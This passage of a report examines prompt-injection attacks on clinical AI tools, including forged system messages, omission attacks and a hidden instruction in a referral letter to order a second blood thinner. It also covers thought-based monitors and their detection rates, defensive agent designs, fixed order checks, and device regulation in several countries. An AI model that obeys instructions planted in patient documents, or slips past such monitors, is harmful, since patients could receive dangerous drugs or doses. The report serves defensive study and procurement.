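| Promote a drug | Plain language | 78% / 24% | 95% / 53% |
| Promote a drug | Forged system message | 14% / 0% | 79% / 21% |

The monitor was least effective against the most successful attack. In text, the forged message made the model recommend nifedipine in all 50 cases, and its thoughts revealed the attack in only 7. With Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor caught nearly all the omission attacks, but it flagged 12% of cases with the forged drug message, the same rate as for clean records.

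Judging the answer alone is also a weak baseline for the omission attack, because nobody can tell that a summary leaves out a cancer without seeing the patient's record. Neither the judge nor the two physicians who checked its ratings of the answers saw the record. A doctor who opened the chart would be more likely to detect the omission, as would a simple program that compared the summary with the chart's list of diagnoses.

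On clean text, the thoughts produced one false alarm in 50 cases for each task. If someone had tampered with one record in 1,000, a monitor with that rate would raise about 20 false alarms for every real attack. The monitor also needs access to the model's activations, which a hospital usually doesn't have with a hosted commercial model. Describing the activations for every token of the answer takes a lot of computing. Hauke and colleagues have not tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it.

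### Limiting what an attack can reach

Systems are safer when their designers assume that some attacks will fool the model. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose designing agents so that untrusted text they read cannot trigger a harmful action.

One way to do this is with two models. For Mrs Calder, a "quarantined" model with no tools would read the referral letter and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as weight and kidney result. A "privileged" model that can draft orders would receive the form but never the letter. If the form accepts only numbers, no instruction can reach the privileged model. However, anything without a field is lost, such as the clinic's remark that she keeps forgetting her evening tablet. The quarantined model could also copy a false number from the letter, or enter a wrong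 one because of hidden instructions in it.

The researchers describe a similar trade-off for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. If it can only display passages from the official leaflet, it can't invent a dose, but a manipulated version could still leave out the passage on who shouldn't take the drug. The researchers analyse these designs but don't measure their effect.

Kearns measured a related approach, which used a framework called TRiSM (trust, risk and security management) to redesign an application that writes medical reports. In the original, one agent had every tool, and users could alter parts of the prompt before the server received them. The redesign split the work among four agents, each with only the data and tools it needed. The server built the prompts, blocked agents from using tools that weren't on their lists, and screened each request for known injection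 phrases.

Kearns ran 500 attacks and generated 800 ordinary reports on five small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Attacks through the library of reference X-rays succeeded 10% of the time after the redesign, down from 31%. For attacks through free-text fields in the chart, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. Altering a request on its way to the server had worked 59% of the time, and the redesign removed that route altogether. The results depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

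| Attacker's goal | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's text | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis, through the X-ray library | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through the chart | 76.7% | 73.3% |

No attack on the redesign revealed a patient's record, but 32 of the 35 attacks that still succeeded changed the Covid-19 finding in the report. An agent that writes reports must be able to state a diagnosis, so taking away its other powers doesn't stop it from stating a false one. Kearns suggests that the library attacks became less effective because text from the library now reached the report writer only through another agent's structured output, much like the form in the two-model design.

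With the redesign, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, although the original design was poor. Reports took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report. The cost per report rose by no more than 20%, except for a 51% rise for the smallest model on Covid-19 reports.

Kearns wrote and scored all the attacks alone, ran each one once per model and design, and did not test attackers who adapt. The study also can't show which changes mattered most. Of the 43 attacks that worked only on the original design, the phrase filter accounts for at most 6 and the tool lists for another 6.

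Kearns proposes protecting the diagnosis by treating the model's output as untrusted. Ordinary software would copy the result from the image-reading program into the finished report, replacing whatever the LLM wrote, and flag any sentence that contradicted that result. Kearns hasn't tested this. It should work well for values that come from a reliable program, but not for a referral letter's recommendation, which has no such source.

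### Fixed checks on orders

A hospital can also have an ordinary program check every order before it takes effect. Suppose an order is for drug $d$ at dose $q$, and $p$ is the patient's record. The program accepts the order only if

$$d \notin C(p) \quad \text{and} \quad q_{\min}(d,p) \le q \le q_{\max}(d,p),$$

where $C(p)$ is the set of drugs that the patient's allergies, pregnancy or other medicines rule out, and the two limits are the lowest and highest acceptable doses. No wording in the letter can persuade this program. The attacker would have to change the facts in $p$, so the program should read them from a source that the model can't edit.

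Such a check would block the thalidomide recommended in Lee and colleagues' test if it was ordered and the record showed the pregnancy. It would also block the drugs that agents in the DTap hospital prescribed despite recorded allergies. The check offers less protection when a chatbot gives advice in free text, because the software first has to identify the drugs and doses correctly. The knowledge-graph check on poisoned models also had to interpret free text, and raised false alarms.

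No published study appears to measure how many injected orders these checks stop. The checks can also stop genuine orders, since doctors sometimes combine interacting drugs on purpose. Hospitals can block only the combinations that are never acceptable and ask a clinician to approve the other interacting combinations.

Goh and colleagues recommend this kind of approval for high-impact actions. In their example, a discharge assistant prepares medication changes but waits for a clinician's approval before updating the list. Approval works best when requests are rare. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and the specialists in Barrit and colleagues' experiment made many harmful choices even though they were neither tired nor overloaded.

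### One letter, two attacks

Suppose Mrs Calder's letter contains a hidden instruction for an agent to order rivaroxaban, a second blood thinner. Taking it with apixaban could cause serious bleeding, and European labelling rules out the combination except when a patient is switching between the two.

In a second attack, someone changes only her kidney result. Under US criteria, her apixaban dose should be halved if she meets two of three conditions, which are an age of at least 80, a weight of no more than 60 kg and a blood creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. She is 79 and weighs 58 kg, so she meets only the weight condition. Her true creatinine is 1.1, but the altered letter gives it as 1.6. The tool therefore recommends 2.5 mg twice a day instead of 5 mg, which leaves her with too little protection against a stroke.

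| Layer | Order for rivaroxaban | False creatinine result |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Probably catches the instruction, but could miss the same request written as a specialist's advice | Finds nothing unusual |
| Trained model | May ignore the instruction | Uses the result, as it would a true one |
| Check against findings | Probably rejects the request | Treats the result as a finding |
| Form with fixed fields | Drops the request if there is no field for recommendations | Passes on 1.6, a valid number |
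| Fixed order check | Blocks the order because apixaban is on her medication list | Accepts 2.5 mg, a standard dose |
| Clinician | Would probably notice two blood thinners | Works out the same dose from the same letter |

The fixed check is the only layer that stops the rivaroxaban however the attacker words the request, provided the medication list is correct. None of the six layers stops the wrong apixaban dose. A stricter program could recalculate the dose from the three criteria and catch a model that had halved it for no reason, but it would still accept 2.5 mg here if the letter was its only source for the creatinine.

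Adding layers of defence helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks independently, only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of attacks get past all three. With the false creatinine, every layer relies on the same number, so they all fail together. To catch it, the hospital could repeat the test or confirm the result with the laboratory whenever an outside result is the only reason to change a dose. This would delay treatment changes for many patients whose letters are genuine, and perhaps require another blood test.

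## What do regulators and buyers require?

Whether a vendor has to build any of these defences depends largely on whether its product is legally a medical device. Device makers generally have to assess foreseeable risks, show that their products are safe and report serious incidents to a regulator. Most other software that doctors use is not subject to those duties, although privacy and consumer law still apply. England is a partial exception. Its DCB0129 standard requires suppliers of digital health software to verify that their products are safe, even if they are not medical devices, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

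### How a scribe becomes a medical device

Whether software is legally a medical device usually depends on its intended purpose, meaning what its maker designs it to do and claims it can do. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Great Britain, applied this test to AI scribes in July 2026. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives the example of a scribe that only summarises consultations for a doctor to check. This scribe is not a medical device, but it would be if its maker claimed that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

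A new feature can also turn a scribe into a medical device. A scribe becomes one if it offers to add suggested diagnoses to its summaries, even with an on-screen warning that they don't replace the usual methods of diagnosis, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. Vendors can add such features to an LLM product quickly, so the MHRA wants them to reassess whether the product is a device with every change.

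Britain's MHRA says that misuse and unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. Under that guidance, Heidi's scribe would not have become a medical device when Mindgard jailbroke it and made it give a diagnosis. The MHRA expects makers to prevent foreseeable misuse by design before resorting to warnings, but its device rules give it little power over a scribe that only summarises.

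### The Australian review

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), reviewed AI scribes because it was concerned that new features were turning some into medical devices. It sent a voluntary survey to about 100 suppliers and received 40 replies, Information Age reports. It then examined the 12 most widely used products, from companies including Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft. Eight had functions likely to meet the definition of a medical device, two needed more information, and two were unlikely to be devices.

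The review classified what the products could do, so it doesn't show that eight of them were unsafe. Some may not need to be on Australia's register of approved devices. The TGA exempts software that only gives recommendations to a health professional, doesn't replace clinical judgement and shows how it produced each recommendation. Exempt software also must not analyse information from another medical device, so some tools that use laboratory results might not qualify, depending on how strictly the TGA applies the rule. Makers of exempt software still have to notify the TGA and meet its safety principles.

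Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, told a conference in August that the agency was moving to take compliance action against companies that had supplied AI scribes as medical devices without approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the TGA had found expanding functions, weak monitoring and too little control of foreseeable risks. Hidden instructions in a referral letter are surely a foreseeable risk, but Duffy did not mention attacks.

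Since 29 July 2026, England and Australia have treated AI scribes that only summarise in much the same way, and many of their published examples are almost identical. England was stricter before then, when suppliers had to register a scribe with the MHRA as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's list of suppliers. Information Age's *Patients deserve right to refuse AI scribes, watchdog warns* still describes these scribes as devices in England, which is out of date.

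The TGA and the MHRA both give an example of a non-device scribe that drafts discharge letters partly from the patient's record, but only the TGA adds that the software must not decide what in the record is relevant. An LLM that reduces a long chart to a one-page letter has to choose what to include, and an attacker could influence that choice to hide Mrs Calder's kidney result. Australia might therefore treat such a tool as a device when Britain would not. But the TGA isn't entirely consistent, because elsewhere its guidance counts selecting information as a device function only if the purpose is to suggest a diagnosis or treatment.

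### Which advisers fall outside the US rules?

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The current interpretation, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued only three weeks earlier. Software has to meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
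2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The tool that advises on Mrs Calder's apixaban would probably qualify if it showed her doctor the kidney result and the dosing rule it used. Any function the vendor added to interpret her scans would be a device. A system that renews prescriptions without a doctor, as Utah's pilot may eventually do, would fail the third criterion.

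The fourth criterion relies on the clinician to catch bad advice. This protects reasonably well against unexplained advice but poorly against manipulated evidence, such as a forged kidney test result.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that vendors meet the criterion by describing the software's intended use, patient population, required inputs and validation in plain language. A vendor could do all of this without testing how the software responds to hostile text.

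The FDA has also relaxed its approach to software that gives only one recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will use "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still technically a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. In one FDA example, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, software uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a report with a specific diagnosis for a clinician to finalise. Software that reads the scan itself would still need to follow the device rules.

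According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the FDA made its January changes without asking for public comment, and its commissioner said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The health secretary can still make an excluded software function subject to device law again by finding, after a comment period, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

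### Security duties for US devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices". These contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to an attack. A company that applies to the FDA to sell one has to provide three main things:

- A plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure.
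- Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, including regular updates and faster patches for critical flaws.
- A software bill of materials, which lists the product's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

A vendor with such a plan would need a better reporting channel than the customer support form that Mindgard used to contact Doctronic. The list of components could also help a hospital find out which products contain the same vulnerable component, but it wouldn't show a model's training text or system prompt.

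The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, sets out what the agency recommends for these applications. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), it adds no new technical requirements to the 2025 version and mainly aligns it with new quality management rules. According to Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance Summary 2026*, the recommendations include a threat model that covers trust boundaries, which are points where data passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust. Mrs Calder's letter crosses one when the software adds it to the prompt, so a good threat model for an AI adviser should include hostile letters.

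However, the recommendations are not binding, and many of the LLM tools described so far may never reach this stage. An adviser that meets the four criteria is not a device, and a scribe that only writes notes usually isn't either. A tool under enforcement discretion doesn't need an application. The rules therefore cover software that reads scans more fully than software that reads letters, even though most potential attackers could tamper with a letter much more easily than with a scan.

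### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 comes closest to legally requiring the defences discussed above. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause a mistake. The last category clearly includes a hidden instruction to recommend the wrong dose, although the article doesn't name prompt injection.

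Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate. A maker can't tell from the text alone whether an attack that works 2% of the time would be acceptable, or whether the maker has to test against attackers who adapt to its defenses. Technical standards are supposed to supply more of this detail.

According to The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. EU device law requires outside assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the apixaban adviser would probably be high-risk. Some assessments have concluded that a scribe is not a device if it only drafts notes for a doctor to confirm, but The Legal 500 describes a growing tendency to treat scribes as devices that need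 an outside assessment.

The Act also lists certain uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, so a triage tool can be high-risk even if it isn't a medical device.

None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Device makers in the EU must already consider information security under device law, which is less specific about attacks on AI.

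The rules can therefore treat the same function very differently from place to place:

| Function | Australia | Great Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a doctor to check | Not a device | Not a device | Usually not a device | Disputed |
| Recommends a dose to a doctor and shows its reasons | Device, perhaps exempt from registration | Device | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Usually a device, and high-risk |
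| Interprets a scan | Device | Device | Device | Device, and usually high-risk |
| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Device | Device | Probably a device | Device, and usually high-risk |

### What certificates do and don't test

A hospital can demand more in a contract than the law requires. Vendors often answer security questions with certificates, most of which cover how the company protects its systems and data.

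A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of a company's controls, such as who can access its servers and how it approves software changes. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls at one point in time, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews them regularly. Either assessment could include prompt injection if the company had identified it as a risk, but a buyer would need to see the full report or the list of controls to find out, because the certificate alone doesn't show this.

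HIPAA, the US law on the privacy and security of health information, requires hospitals and their contractors to protect health records against improper access, alteration and loss. The government doesn't certify products under it, so "HIPAA compliant" is usually the vendor's own claim. The tool could follow a hidden instruction in Mrs Calder's letter even if the vendor kept every record private and stored the letter exactly as it arrived.

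A penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system, could reveal the problem if the testers attack the model as well as the servers. T-Pro, which sells a scribe, describes an annual test of its application's infrastructure and the connections that other software uses. A product could pass such a test and still follow instructions contained in a letter, unless the testers also checked for this.

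NHS England asks buyers to check for similar certificates, including Cyber Essentials, a UK scheme for basic protections. It also warns them about indirect prompt injection, but its example is the theft of personal data, not harmful advice. It keeps a list of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

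Contracts also commonly set the percentage of time that the service must be available. NHS England's example is 99.9%, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. A tool that gave manipulated advice every day could still meet that target.

### What a hospital can ask for

In a letter to hospital leaders, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the NHS and the MHRA say that contracts should give buyers the right to audit compliance and manage changes, including when a vendor updates the AI model. A hospital could turn this into more specific terms:

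1. Adversarial test results for the finished product. The vendor should state the version, the number of attacks, whether the testers could revise them, and how often the result was severe harm. It should also report how often the tool refused valid questions.
2. Notice of changes to the model, the system prompt, the filters or the sources that the tool searches. The hospital needs enough time to retest before the change takes effect, and a way to delay or reverse it.
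3. A named security contact with a deadline for replies, and permission for the hospital's own staff to test the product. The vendor should also promise to tell the hospital about serious flaws that others report.
4. A way for the hospital to turn off the tool itself, without waiting for the vendor. It should be able to turn off individual functions too, such as importing letters, so that a flaw in one doesn't force it to give up the rest.
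5. Logs of the full input behind each answer, for an agreed period, so that staff can trace the effects of a manipulated letter.

Retesting a tool after a change can be a small project. If an update makes the tool fail on 5% of a certain kind of attack, 59 independent attacks of that kind have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. The hospital should keep its test attacks private, because a vendor that knew them could fix only those failures.

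An off switch is useful only if someone has the authority to use it at night and staff can still do their work without the system. A hospital that relies on an AI scribe for every note might hesitate to turn it off because of an unconfirmed report, so staff should practise working without the scribe.

Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, or the staff to interpret the test results. A national buyer could require one set of tests and share the results with every hospital, which would also save vendors from repeating the tests. Contracts also matter because suing a vendor later may not fully protect the hospital. NHS England warns that NHS organisations may still be liable for claims over AI products, and that there is little case law on the subject.

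### Would stricter rules help?

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a British professional body for doctors, has criticised the MHRA's decision on scribes. It argues that summarising requires deciding what matters, and that a scribe's summary may influence a diagnosis whatever its maker claims. The RCP also objects that two similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently, and that more responsibility for errors will fall on doctors and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that some doctors and patient advocates share this concern, because the decision relies on doctors to judge products they haven't been trained to assess.

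The RCP's argument fits the evidence on attacks fairly well. Leaving something out of a summary can do as much harm as adding a false recommendation, and a doctor is less likely to notice the omission. An attack also works the same way however the vendor describes the product.

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay also does harm. The MHRA (2026) expects its guidance to speed up the adoption of lower-risk scribes, which give doctors more time with patients. That benefit can be large, judging by the New Zealand hospital trial of Heidi's scribe. Strict rules may also favour large companies that can handle the paperwork. If hospitals can't provide an approved tool, some doctors will probably use a general chatbot that nobody at the hospital has checked.

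Device rules could also delay security fixes. The FDA generally doesn't need to review a patch that only improves security, but retraining a model to resist injected instructions may make its medical answers worse, as it did with Meta-SecAlign. A regulator would have good reason to review such a change, and patients would remain exposed to the flaw during the review.

Regulating every AI scribe as a medical device might also achieve less than either side expects. In Great Britain, only devices in class IIa or above need certification by an outside body. The NHS used to require Class I registration, which didn't guarantee that anyone independent had tested the product by attacking it. The loss of monitoring when scribes aren't regulated as devices is probably more important, because device makers must track problems after a product goes on sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

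A narrower rule could avoid some of these costs. Regulators or national buyers could require adversarial testing and incident reports for any tool that reads text from outside the hospital and can write in the chart or draft orders. The rule could apply whether or not the tool is a medical device, as NHS England's clinical safety standard already does. Monitoring would still need to improve. Duffy said the TGA could not make approval easier for AI products yet because there was no reliable way to tell developers how their products perform in use.
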